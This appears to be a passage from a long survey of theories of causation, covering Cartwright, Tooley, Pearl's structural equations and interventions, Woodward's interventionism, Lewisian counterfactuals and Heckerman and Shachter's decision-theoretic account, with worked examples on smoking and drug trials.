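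Acting on a causal law can also destroy it. Winding up a toy soldier makes it march, but winding it too tightly can break it. The economist Robert Lucas warned that economic policy often has this problem. An economic regularity depends on the decisions of many individuals, and a government that tries to exploit it may change those decisions.

Cartwright also argues that an association can guide action without being causal. When her husband, Stuart Hampshire, was retiring from Oxford and considering a job at Stanford, he told her that he would live longer if he bought TIAA insurance. She thinks he was right, because he would qualify by becoming a professor in California, away from the unhealthy air of the Thames Valley. Similarly, a pilot can steer by keeping a needle in the centre of a dial, although the needle does not turn the aircraft.

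But Hampshire could rely on the association only because he knew how he would come to buy the insurance. Someone who bought a policy without changing jobs would gain nothing. The example shows that an effective act need not itself cause the result, but not that people can choose without causal knowledge.

Cartwright now thinks people should look for what she calls nomological machines, which are stable arrangements of parts that produce regular connections between inputs and outputs. Pushing a lever on a toaster makes toast, while pushing one in a car makes the car accelerate, so we have to know what a lever is part of to know what it will do.

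Followers of Hume can argue that if the structure of a machine explains which strategies work, it may be enough to describe the parts and the regularities they follow, without adding causal laws. Cartwright would not accept this, because she thinks the parts have powers, and that these powers explain why we can reassemble the same parts to produce different laws. A Humean could reply that talk of powers only summarizes how the parts behave in various arrangements. But the Humean would still have to say how the parts would behave in arrangements nobody has tried, which someone designing a new policy often needs to know.

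### Reconciling Russell and Cartwright

Cartwright agrees with Russell that the fundamental theories of physics contain no causes. According to Field's *Causation in a physical world* (2003), she concludes that those theories are incomplete, while Russell concluded that the notion of cause is useless. *Causal Realism and the Laws of Nature* (2022) says that Field regards reconciling their arguments as the central problem in the metaphysics of causation. A solution would have to explain why people need causal notions to choose well, preferably without adding anything to physics.

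Eagle develops a point of Field's that shows why this is difficult. As with Russell's slot machine, a cause that guarantees its effect has to include everything that might interfere. To guarantee what happens in a room one second from now, someone would have to control everything within about 300,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. People hang mosquito nets without such control, and the nets do reduce malaria, even though the laws allow countless ways for something to interfere with them.

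Eagle sees three options. We could eliminate causes, but then we would lose the distinction between effective and ineffective strategies. We could try to reduce them to physics, but the laws alone do not imply that mosquito nets work. Or we could supplement physics with further information, such as how likely various kinds of interference are. Eagle interprets Cartwright's homogeneous situations as such a supplement. By holding the other causes fixed, we assume that the surroundings affect every case in the same way, much as we assume that nothing outside will upset one of Russell's practically isolated systems.

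Such information is not part of physics, but it need not be causal. Probabilities or counterfactuals might be enough, although Eagle suspects that choosing the right counterfactuals already requires some causal knowledge. Because of the causal exclusion problem, he explores the idea that causal models are useful fictions. Frank Ramsey and Price look for an answer in a deliberating person's position.

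Someone could also question the premise that Russell and Cartwright share. Weaver argues for causation in physics partly on the grounds that experimental physicists use effective strategies too. A follower of Russell can reply that what experimenters need in the laboratory may not appear in the theories they test.

### Tooley's case for irreducible causation

Cartwright's argument concerns what people need in order to act. Michael Tooley argues more directly that causal relations are a basic part of the world. In *Causation*, Tooley (2026) treats causation as a theoretical relation between events. We can explain it by its role in a theory, but it does not consist of anything non-causal. Tooley also rejects the view that we observe causation directly and so need not analyse it.

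One of Tooley's arguments in the chapter *Humean Reductionism* is about chance. Suppose that, according to a law, having property P causes an object to acquire property Q with a probability of 75%, but over the long run 76% of objects with P acquire Q. There might be strong theoretical reasons to keep the 75% figure, and good evidence that objects sometimes acquire Q without any cause, just often enough to account for the difference. We should then believe that, of every 76 objects that had P and then acquired Q, P caused the change in 75 and the change happened spontaneously in one. But nothing non-causal distinguishes that one from the others, since the laws and the chances are the same for all of them. Tooley concludes that causal relations are further facts.

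A reductionist can deny that there is any fact about which object changed spontaneously, just as in the case of the two wizards. Tooley would reply that we have evidence for both processes, and that it is odd to accept them in general but deny that either was at work in a particular case. The argument has some force, but its conclusion would not help anyone choose a strategy. A person who wants an object to acquire Q needs to know how often objects do so with P and without it, but not which of the successes P caused.

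Another argument concerns the direction of causation, which many reductionists hope to derive from physical processes that run in one direction, such as the increase of entropy or the spreading of ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Tooley imagines a god who creates a world governed by Newton's laws and works out its state thousands of years later. The god then creates a second world that starts in that later state, but with every velocity reversed. The second world goes through the first world's history backwards, so ripples close in on the centre of the pond and entropy falls. If causation runs towards higher entropy, later events in the second world cause earlier ones, even though the god started that world at its earliest moment.

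Reductionists can reply that causes come before their effects, but Tooley points out that they would then have to treat the direction of time as basic. They could also say that the two worlds differ only in which end we call the beginning. The god makes this harder to accept, but the god's act of creation is a cause, so the example already assumes a direction of causation.

Tooley also describes a world that contains only two spheres, joined by a rod and rotating around each other forever. The rod makes the spheres accelerate, so there are causes, but there is no entropy or spreading of waves to give them a direction. Papineau rejects such examples because he thinks causation depends on large-scale structure, so a very simple world with causes is impossible, even if we can imagine one. His view is consistent, but it will not convince anyone who finds the spheres a clear case of causation.

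### Recovering arrows from independences

In a world as complicated as ours, patterns of correlation can tell us a good deal about causes. Papineau sets out the reasoning for anxiety, weight and high blood pressure. Anxiety and weight are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with blood pressure. To find the arrows, he makes three assumptions:

- If two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause. More generally, if a correlation remains when we fix some other variables, the causal link does not run only through those variables. Papineau calls this Reichenbach's Principle, and uses it in place of the causal Markov condition.
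- If two variables are uncorrelated, neither causes the other and they have no common cause. This is the simplest case of the faithfulness condition, which says that every independence reflects the absence of a causal link.
- The data include every common cause of the variables being studied. This is causal sufficiency.

Anxiety and blood pressure are correlated, and weight cannot be their common cause because it is uncorrelated with anxiety, so one of the two must cause the other. The same reasoning applies to weight and blood pressure. That leaves four ways to draw the arrows. In two of them, blood pressure is the middle of a chain, and in another it is the common cause of anxiety and weight. All three would make anxiety and weight correlated, but they are not. The only graph left is the collider, in which anxiety and weight both influence blood pressure.

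Other patterns leave the direction open. A chain and a fork fit the same independences, and if we know only that X and Y are correlated, either may cause the other. A further variable can settle the direction. For example, if it is correlated with Y but not with X, then Y does not cause X. Papineau cites a proof that, whenever the correlations leave the order open, some possible further correlations would settle it. But the variables we would need may not exist.

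The assumptions can also fail. Water levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, but neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. The philosopher Germund Hesslow described a failure of faithfulness. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancies, which cause clots too. If the two effects cancelled exactly, pills and clots would be uncorrelated, while both would still be correlated with pregnancy. If we then applied the reasoning that worked for blood pressure, we would conclude that blood clots cause pregnancy.

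An exact balance like this would be a remarkable coincidence, so researchers can usually ignore the possibility. But an approximate balance is more likely, and in a limited sample it can look exact. Even the possibility of an exact balance is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define causation by correlations, as it was with the two coins and the bell.

The method does not help with the smoking table, because smoking, exercise and heart disease are all correlated with one another, and each pair remains correlated when we fix the third. There are six ways to draw arrows between every pair without making a loop, and with no independences to work from, all six fit the numbers equally well.

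A fourth variable could help us decide whether the right comparison is 40% against 30% or 28% against 42%. Suppose that cigarette prices differ from town to town and influence how much people smoke. If smoking leads people to exercise, prices should be correlated with exercise. If exercise leads people to smoke, prices and exercise should be independent, because smoking is then a collider between them. But this test relies on further causal assumptions, in line with a later slogan of Cartwright's that Eagle quotes, "No causes in, no causes out". We would have to assume that prices affect exercise only through smoking, and that nothing else, such as the wealth of a town, influences both prices and exercise.

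## Structural equations and interventions

A structural causal model states causal assumptions as equations, so that anyone who accepts them can calculate what follows. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition in four parts:

- Observed variables V₁, …, Vₙ, whose values the model accounts for.
- Background variables U, which stand for everything outside the model that affects the observed variables.
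- A function for each observed variable, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), which gives its value from its direct causes paᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and its background term uᵢ.
- A probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

In the smoking example, let E, S and H equal 1 for people who exercise, smoke and have heart disease, and 0 for people who don't. Suppose that exercise influences smoking. These equations then reproduce the whole table:

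E ← 1 if Uₑ < 0.5, otherwise 0

S ← 1 if Uₛ < 0.2 + 0.6E, otherwise 0

H ← 1 if Uₕ < 0.5 − 0.4E + 0.1S, otherwise 0

The three background terms are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If a person exercises, they smoke when Uₛ is below 0.8, which has a probability of 80%. All the chance in the model comes from these terms, so if we knew a person's three values, we could work through the equations in order to find out whether that person exercises, smokes and has heart disease.

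### Why the equations run one way

The arrow replaces an equals sign because rearranging a structural equation changes its meaning. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, explains this with a circuit that has two components. A multiplier doubles its input X to give Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to give Z:

Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1

We can also write the same facts as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, but these equations describe a different circuit, in which Z determines Y and Y determines X. Suppose someone forces Y to be 0. In the original circuit, this overrides the multiplier, so X stays the same and Z becomes 1. In the other circuit, X becomes 0 and Z stays the same.

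More algebra gives 2X − 2Y + Z = 1 and 2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3. These have the same solutions again, but neither is the equation for Y, so we cannot tell what to override when we force Y to be 0. A causal model therefore contains more than the solutions of its equations. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and the modeller assumes that someone could change one mechanism without changing the others. Early economists called this property autonomy. It can fail, as when California reduced class sizes and the quality of teaching fell.

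The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a statistical version of the same point. Compare two models, with background terms U, V and W:

- Model 1: Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V
- Model 2: Y = aX + U and Z = dX + W

If d = b + ac and W = cU + V, both models imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But changing Y from outside would change Z only in Model 1.

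Because W contains U, the background terms in Model 2 are correlated, so Papineau's proposal for reducing causation would favour Model 1. However, an omitted common cause of Y and Z would also make the background terms correlated. To rule that out, we would have to know that we had omitted nothing.

### Replacing an equation

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. According to Pearl, the economist Herman Wold first proposed modelling interventions this way in 1960. In the smoking model, do(S = 1) makes everyone smoke, but half the population still exercises because the equation for E has not changed.

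When the background terms are independent, there is a simple formula for the result. The joint probability of the observed variables is then a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

For the smoking model, this is P(e) P(s | e) P(h | e, s). An intervention removes the factor for the variable that someone sets:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taking the product over every variable except X,

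for values that agree with X = x, and zero for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. Here it removes P(s | e), the tendency of exercisers to smoke, and leaves P(e) P(h | e, s). Adding up over exercisers and non-exercisers gives:

- P(H = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%
- P(H = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

Papineau's method gave these same figures. If smoking influences exercise instead, the product is P(s) P(e | s) P(h | e, s). Removing P(s) leaves the share of exercisers among smokers in the formula, so the results are 28% and 42%. The graph thus determines which factors to hold fixed, so we don't have to apply Cartwright's rule separately.

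The formula can fail if one background variable affects two observed ones. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians choose between two treatments. The patient's age, which is missing from the data, affects both the choice and the chance of recovery. Age is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly along it. Physicians give treatment A to patients above 0.8 and treatment B to everyone else. With one choice of recovery thresholds, patients recover under A if they are below 0.4 and under B if they are below 0.2. In the clinic's records, nobody who received A recovered, while 25% of those who received B did. But if the clinic gave everyone A, 40% would recover, against 20% if it gave everyone B. The truncated factorisation gives the wrong answer here when applied only to the recorded variables, but we can still get the right one from the definition of an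 intervention, by replacing the equation for treatment and solving the model.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by carrying out the replacement physically. As Pearl describes it, the experimenter makes treatment depend on a coin toss instead of on patients' circumstances. The method depends on the assumption that nothing about the patients influences the coin.

An intervention can also replace an equation with a rule. For example, a doctor might treat only patients with high blood pressure. Bareinboim and colleagues model such a policy by making it the new equation for treatment. Other interventions add an influence without removing the old ones. An experimenter who gives people random amounts of extra money adds to their income without changing their wages.

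### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of question, which call for different information:

| Kind of question | Example | Answer in the smoking model |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How common is heart disease among people who smoke? | 28% |
| Intervention (doing) | How common would it be if everyone smoked? | 40% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | How many smokers with heart disease would have escaped it by not smoking? | 36% |

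A simpler model shows how to answer a counterfactual question. Let Y be a pupil's mark in a test, let T be 1 if the pupil had a tutor and 0 otherwise, and suppose that Y = 2T + U. A pupil who had a tutor got 5. To find out what the same pupil would have got without one, we take three steps:

1. Use what happened to work out the background term. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Replace the equation for T with T = 0.
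3. Solve the new model with the same background term, which gives Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

If U averages 1 among all pupils, their average mark without tutors would be 1. We can tell from the mark of 5 that this pupil would have done better than that. In many models, the evidence leaves several values of U possible. We then carry out the last two steps for each value and weight each answer by the probability of that value.

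The same method gives the 36% in the table. An exerciser who smokes and has heart disease must have a Uₕ below 0.2, and would have avoided the disease by not smoking if Uₕ was at least 0.1. Half of the 80 people in this group would have avoided it, as would one sixth of the 60 non-exercisers who smoke and have heart disease. That makes 50 of the 140, or 36%.

This answer depends on the functions as well as on the probabilities. Suppose instead that one background number determines whether a person would get heart disease as a smoker, and an independent number determines whether they would get it as a non-smoker. We can choose the cut-offs so that every rate in the table and every effect of an intervention stays the same. But 90% of the 80 exercisers and half of the 60 non-exercisers would then have avoided heart disease, a total of 102 of the 140, or 73%. We could not distinguish the two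 models by an experiment that compares smokers with non-smokers, because we can observe each person only as one or the other.

Someone deciding whether to smoke doesn't need to know which model is right, since the risks are 40% and 30% in both, but a court deciding whether smoking caused a particular person's illness does need to know.

Pearl also uses interventions to define cause. Y is a cause of Z if, when we remove the equation for Y and set Y's value ourselves, the solution for Z depends on the value we choose. To apply this definition, we must know which equation is the equation for Y. The diagram supplies that information, so the theory takes as given that each mechanism determines one variable from certain others.

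### Woodward's definition of a cause

James Woodward wanted to explain what causal claims mean, including those that Pearl's models assume. Woodward describes an intervention as a process in the world, represented by a variable I. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that I must meet to count as an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I is the only cause of X, so the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
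- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X is a cause of I.
- I does not change any other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Suppose an experimenter gives a useless drug to patients, who recover because taking a pill gives them hope. Giving the pill affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, so it is not an intervention on the drug with respect to recovery. Someone who sets a barometer's needle after checking the air pressure breaks the third condition, since air pressure also causes storms. Persuading people to give up smoking by offering them free gym membership breaks the fourth condition.

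Woodward then defines a direct cause relative to a set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities for Y, while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y. In Hesslow's example, if the two effects of birth control pills cancelled exactly, the pills would be a direct cause of blood clots without being a total cause.

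The definition also handles the bell that rings when two coins show the same face. If we hold the second coin at heads, turning the first one over changes whether the bell rings. The first coin is therefore a cause of the ringing, even though the two are uncorrelated.

Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds that Woodward's use of the word "possible" allows several readings. On one of them, X causes Y whenever no intervention on X is possible, so everything would cause itself. Baumgartner thinks that in 2003 Woodward meant that X does not cause Y if no such intervention is possible. By 2008 Woodward was treating causal claims of that kind as ill-defined rather than false.

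Pearl's do(X = x) does not require that any process could set X. This makes it easier to apply, but it may also count some non-causal relations as causal. A law relates the measured spins of two entangled particles, so if we set one in the equations, the other changes. But physicists think that nobody can use one spin to control the other, and most deny that one causes the other. Requiring that an intervention be possible also rules out causation here.

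The moon causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to move the moon without also disturbing the tides by another route. Woodward replies that an intervention counts as possible if we can use a well-supported theory to work out what it would do, and we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would change. This preserves the claim that the moon causes the tides, but it makes what counts as a cause depend partly on which theories we have and what we can describe with them.

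### Is the definition circular?

Critics object that Woodward explains causation in terms of intervention and intervention in terms of causation, since to intervene on X is to cause X to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this understates the problem, because all four conditions in his definition of an intervention use causal terms. To know that a process is an intervention, we need to know what it causes, what causes it, and what else causes Y. On Woodward's account, these are claims about what would happen under further interventions, which must meet the same conditions. Someone who didn't already know what a cause was could not learn it from these definitions.

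Woodward's main reply is that the conditions do not mention whether X causes Y. To find out whether a drug cures a disease, we need to know that a coin toss decided who got the drug and that the toss did not affect recovery in any other way. We don't need to know already whether the drug works. If we did, it would be hard to see how anyone could learn from an experiment.

The definition also conflicts with other accounts about particular cases, so it cannot be empty. Suppose a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies. An intervention to make the gardener water the plant would have saved it, so under this definition the failure to water it was a cause of its death. Accounts that require energy to pass from cause to effect imply that the failure was not a cause.

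In *Is Non-Reductive Conceptual Analysis a Meta-Philosophical Problem for Theories of Causation?*, Reutlinger (2011) adds that philosophers accept similar definitions elsewhere. For example, people hope for something if they want it, do not know that it is so, and believe that it is possible. This definition is informative even though wanting, knowing and believing are states of mind, as hoping is.

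The comparison supports Woodward only up to a point. We can explain wanting and believing without mentioning hope, but Woodward's definition of an intervention needs the notion of a cause. His reply shows that we can test one causal claim by relying on others, which is enough for someone running an experiment. In practice, we can stop at a claim nobody doubts, such as that a patient's income does not influence how a coin lands. But the definition does not explain what causation is in non-causal terms.

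The reply therefore requires giving up reduction. Reutlinger accepts this, and says that we should prefer a reductive account if one captured scientists' causal claims and distinguished causal structures equally well. Causation is a basic notion of Woodward's theory, which leaves open whether causation is also basic in the world.

Some critics think Woodward has to say more about what makes counterfactuals true. They argue that each one must be true because of something non-counterfactual, such as a law of nature, and that we could then explain causation by laws without mentioning interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that there may well be a chemical explanation of why a drug would help, but it is an open question whether anyone can describe the chemistry without relying on further counterfactuals.

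Giving up on reduction makes it easier to account for causes that no human can manipulate. Older theories struggled with these causes because they tried to avoid circularity by starting from human action. *How do causes depend on us?* (Ismael 2015) presents the interventionist position that we cannot describe interventions without causal terms but can describe them without mentioning humans. A gust of wind can be an intervention if it has the right causes and effects. Price doubts that this removes the human element. Some statisticians and economists start from decisions instead of interventions.

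### The whole universe

Pearl believes that interventions answer Russell's argument from the symmetry of physical equations. To say that A causes B and not the reverse is to compare two altered models, one without the equation for A and one without the equation for B. Pearl imagines Russell objecting that there is only one world and one set of equations, and largely agrees. If a model includes the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene. But scientists nearly always study a part of the universe and treat the rest as background, so they can ask what would happen if something in the background changed that part.

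Philosophers disagree about the remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Reutlinger's objection that we can imagine the universe in a different state at some moment and use the laws to calculate what would happen next. This is true, but if the laws work in both directions, we can also calculate how the past would have been different. To prevent that, we would have to cut the link between the chosen state and earlier states while keeping its link to later ones. Symmetric laws give us no reason to cut one link and not the other. Pearl found the same difficulty in the rearranged equations for the circuit.

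If Pearl is right, a complete physical theory of the universe would contain no causes, as Russell held, but Russell was wrong to conclude that science could do without them. This is close to the neo-Russellian view. Russell's practically isolated systems also matter more in Pearl's models than they did for Russell, because Pearl holds that a boundary between a system and its surroundings makes causal claims possible.

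The remark shows that we cannot use an account based on outside intervention to find fundamental causes in the universe, but it does not prove that there are none. Tooley or Maudlin could reply that this limitation is a defect of the account, because earlier states of the universe produce later ones whether or not anything could interfere with them.

Pearl goes further and says that how we divide up the universe determines the direction of causation. His example is a person who watches an object while moving it by hand. If we study the object, the hand's motion changes the path of the light. If we study the brain, the light causes the hand to move. But the example doesn't show that direction depends on our choice, because the hand, the light and the brain form a loop over time. The hand affects the light, which then affects a later movement of the hand. Both claims are true, and choosing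 what to study only determines which part of the loop we describe. Similarly, moving a barometer's needle does not cause a storm, however we divide up the weather.

### Starting from counterfactuals

Lewis hoped to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, without using causal terms. On his account, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them. We find out what would have happened without an event by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which it did not occur. Large violations of the laws of nature count most against similarity, then differences in particular facts, then small violations.

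Suppose a barometer falls before a storm. In the most similar worlds where it did not fall, a "small miracle" held up the needle and the air pressure still dropped. The storm still comes, so the barometer did not cause it. Cutting the arrow into the barometer gives the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lewis's similarity ranking works because it roughly picks out the relationships that would survive an intervention. Lewis could say instead that interventions work because they resemble small miracles. His account takes laws and similarity as basic. Both are meant to be non-causal, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose this ranking except to get the causal answers right.

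Two papers from 2025 apply counterfactuals to actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, begin with a definition that Joseph Halpern and Pearl gave for structural equations. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her throw broke the bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it. The equations, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, are:

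- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit.
- The bottle breaks if either rock hits.

Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and intervene so that Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw does not qualify as a cause by the same method, because we would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and it actually hit.

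Halpern and Pass restate this without equations. A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

- A and B are both true.
- There is some true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false.
- A is minimal, which means roughly that it includes nothing unnecessary.

The definition applies to any theory of when counterfactuals are true, including Lewis's. It also covers causes that the older definition could not, such as a person's beliefs, or the fact that one thing or another happened. It allows backtracking, in which we imagine that an event's own causes were different too. When C and the other statements are restricted to simple facts about the variables, the new definition agrees with the older one.

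The choice of which statements can serve as C greatly affects what counts as a cause. Suppose C could be the statement "Suzy threw if and only if the sun rose this morning". This is true, since both things happened. If Suzy had not thrown and the statement were still true, the sun would not have risen, so her throw would meet the second condition for causing the sunrise. Halpern and Pass therefore define causes relative to a language, which limits the statements that can serve as C. They take both the language and the truth of the counterfactuals as given. Using structural equations to decide which counterfactuals are true would reintroduce causal assumptions.

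Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, replace Lewis's loose notion of similarity with an exact one. They describe a state by a set V of basic statements that are true in it and a "causal base" C of rules. A state (C′, V′) is at least as similar to the actual state (C, V) as another state (C″, V″) if it meets both of these conditions:

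- It keeps every actual rule that (C″, V″) keeps.
- It differs from the actual facts only where (C″, V″) also differs from them.

In one example, pressing key 3 in a video game makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key, and the character is standing still. Suppose the player pressed key 3. In one of the closest states, the rule still holds and the character jumps. In another, the rule no longer holds and the character stays still, which changes fewer facts but loses a rule. Neither state is closer, so the character *might* jump. If we also suppose that the rule still holds, the character *would* jump. In this theory, a small miracle is the smallest change to the rules that makes the supposition possible.

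Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that this language can express Halpern's definition of actual causation exactly, without the notion of intervention. The proof supports their conclusion that intervention is not needed as a primitive notion. But dropping one rule while keeping the others is very similar to replacing one equation, and the theory does not explain what makes a rule belong in the causal base. For example, "The barometer falls if and only if the air pressure drops" is true whichever influences the other, so a modeller has to decide whether to enter it as the rule for the barometer or for the air pressure.

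## Defining cause from what a decision-maker can choose

A modeller who enters a rule for the barometer instead of the air pressure is judging which of the two influences the other. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, try to explain such judgements by starting from a person who has a choice to make. They object to some earlier theories for taking cause as basic, since statisticians and others disagree about what it means. They object to others, like Pearl's, for taking interventions as basic, since we need to understand cause and effect to recognise an intervention.

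### Acts, states and consequences

Heckerman and Shachter borrow their basic notions from Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice. An act is something a person can choose. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. A state of the world describes everything relevant that the person does not choose. An act and a state together determine the consequence, so someone who is unsure about the consequence of an act must be unsure about the state.

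In Savage's example, someone making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be bad. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if it is good and ruins the other five if it is bad. Breaking it into a saucer first is safer but leaves a saucer to wash.

The cook can find out the state by looking at the egg, but in most decisions nobody can observe it. Someone deciding whether to smoke, who cares only about heart disease, faces four states, because each of the two acts could lead to either outcome. In general, with *a* acts and *c* consequences, we need at most cᵃ states. The table gives the probabilities of the four smoking states in the two versions of the smoking model that differed in how many smokers with heart disease would have avoided it by not smoking.

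| State | If the person smokes | If not | Version with one background number | Version with two independent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease | No disease | 10% | 24% |
| 2 | No disease | Disease | 0% | 14% |
| 3 | Disease | Disease | 30% | 16% |
| 4 | No disease | No disease | 60% | 46% |

Smoking leads to disease in states 1 and 3, which together have a probability of 40% in both versions. Not smoking leads to disease in states 2 and 3, which together have a probability of 30%. The person either smokes or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes.

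### Causes relative to a decision

A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the decision-maker thinks possible, it would take the same value whichever act she chose. Otherwise it is responsive. Heart disease is responsive to smoking because she thinks state 1 is possible, and in that state whether she gets heart disease depends on whether she smokes.

A variable can respond to a choice and still be independent of it. Suppose someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it does not know the bet. In either state, heads or tails, switching the bet would change whether the bettor wins, so winning responds to the bet. But the probability of winning is one half whichever way she bets, so winning is also independent of the bet.

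To define causes among variables that nobody chooses directly, Heckerman and Shachter need a weaker notion. Write X[s, d] for the value X takes in state s if the person chooses act d. Then X is unresponsive to the decision *in states limited by Y* if, for every possible state s and any two acts d₁ and d₂,

Y[s, d₁] = Y[s, d₂] implies X[s, d₁] = X[s, d₂].

X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by Y if switching acts never changes X without also changing Y. A set of variables C is a set of causes of X, relative to the decision, if X is unresponsive to the decision in states limited by C and no smaller part of C meets this condition. C may include the decision itself, but not X.

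Their main example is a doctor who recommends for or against a drug. The patient then takes it or not, and recovers or not. Each recommendation can have four results, so there are 4² = 16 states. The doctor thinks 12 of them possible:

| Type of patient | Possible states | States the doctor rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Complier: follows the advice | Recovers only with the drug, only without it, always, or never | None |
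| Defier: does the opposite | The same four | None |
| Always taker: takes the drug whatever the advice | Recovers, or does not, whatever the advice | Recovery depends on the advice (two states) |
| Never taker: refuses the drug whatever the advice | Recovers, or does not, whatever the advice | Recovery depends on the advice (two states) |

Recovery is responsive to the recommendation because some compliers recover only with the drug. The advice doesn't change whether always takers and never takers take the drug, and in every state the doctor thinks possible, it doesn't change whether they recover either. Recovery is therefore unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by taking the drug, which makes taking the drug a cause of recovery relative to the recommendation. Recovery is not a cause of taking the drug, because for some compliers the advice changes whether they take the drug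 but not whether they recover.

The direction of causation thus depends on which states the decision-maker thinks possible, and it disappears if there are too few. In the coin example, a bettor wins exactly when her bet matches the coin. Switching bets can't change whether she matches without changing whether she wins, or vice versa, so each causes the other. If the person tossing the coin might cheat, so that the bettor could lose despite matching, then matching causes winning but not the reverse.

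The definition gives an odd result if the advice has an effect of its own. Suppose some never takers recover just because a doctor's recommendation cheers them up. Holding fixed whether they take the drug then no longer makes recovery unresponsive to the recommendation. Any larger set of variables that did so would have to include the recommendation, which is enough by itself, so taking the drug is not a cause of recovery relative to this decision, however well the drug works. It would be a cause again only if we added another decision, such as whether to give the drug by force.

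Heckerman and Shachter accept a similar result about genes. They prove that a variable nobody chooses can be among the causes only if it responds to the decisions. A gene that affects how patients react to the drug is therefore not a cause of recovery relative to the recommendation, because the recommendation doesn't change a patient's genes. The gene could be a cause if we imagined a decision that would change it, such as gene therapy. That decision need not be feasible, but we must specify it.

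They think this requirement makes causal claims more precise, such as the claim that gender causes breast cancer. The imagined decision could be to change an embryo's chromosomes at conception or to operate on a baby at birth. Someone could believe that changing the chromosomes would affect the risk of breast cancer but that the operation would not. For that person, gender is a cause of breast cancer relative to the decision about chromosomes but not the one about the operation.

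A critic could reply that the two decisions change different things, chromosomes and anatomy, and that the word "gender" covers both. With more precise variables, the causal claims might not depend on the decision. This reply is harder to make about another of their examples, a cylinder of gas with a movable top. We can set the pressure by putting weights on the top, in which case the volume responds, or set the volume by fixing the top in place, in which case the pressure responds. Each is a cause of the other relative to a different decision, although the same equation relates them in both cases. The critic could answer that an added weight pushes the top down, and the pressure of the gas rises as its volume shrinks, so the direction seems to reverse only because the model leaves out how the gas settles over time.

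### Defining an intervention

Heckerman and Shachter call a decision a *direct intervention* on X if X responds to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. The decision then affects other variables only by changing X. An *atomic intervention* is a direct intervention whose options are to leave X alone or to set it to any one of its values. Pearl's do(X = x) represents this kind of intervention.

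Suppose we want to know whether thinking of oneself as wealthy makes people happy, so we give someone a large sum of money and tell them it is stolen. For a person who does not care where money comes from, this could be an atomic intervention on feeling wealthy. Most people would care, so the gift would also affect their happiness directly. Heckerman and Shachter use this case to argue that Pearl should not treat atomic interventions as primitive. Under their own definition, we would check whether the gift could change a person's happiness without changing whether they feel wealthy.

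The test can give different results for similar acts. A small payment for taking a drug may be a direct intervention on taking it, but a large payment may not be, because patients might spend the money on better health care. Giving patients a drug secretly is a direct intervention if the drug itself works. If it works only as a placebo, secrecy removes the effect, so the act changes recovery in a way other than through taking the drug.

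Some variables cannot have atomic interventions at the same time. For example, nobody can let the top of the gas cylinder move freely under weights while fixing it in place. Pearl's models, by contrast, allow an intervention on every variable.

The construction also gives a meaning to the background terms in structural equations. A patient's type (complier, defier, always taker or never taker) describes how taking the drug depends on the advice, and Heckerman and Shachter call it a *mapping variable*. It is unresponsive to the advice, because advice does not change how the patient would react to each recommendation. They prove that we get Pearl's structural equations, with mapping variables as the background terms, if each variable has its own atomic intervention and its causes are that intervention and its parents in the graph. These terms need not be independent. For example, a gene might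 affect both whether patients follow advice and how they react to the drug.

We can also use the states to answer counterfactual questions. Suppose the doctor recommended the drug, and the patient took it and recovered. The patient could be a complier who recovers only with the drug, a complier who always recovers, or an always taker who recovers. Suppose these states had probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10% beforehand. The patient would also have recovered after the opposite advice only in the last two states, so the chance of that is (10 + 10)/40, or 50%.

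### Dawid's account without counterfactuals

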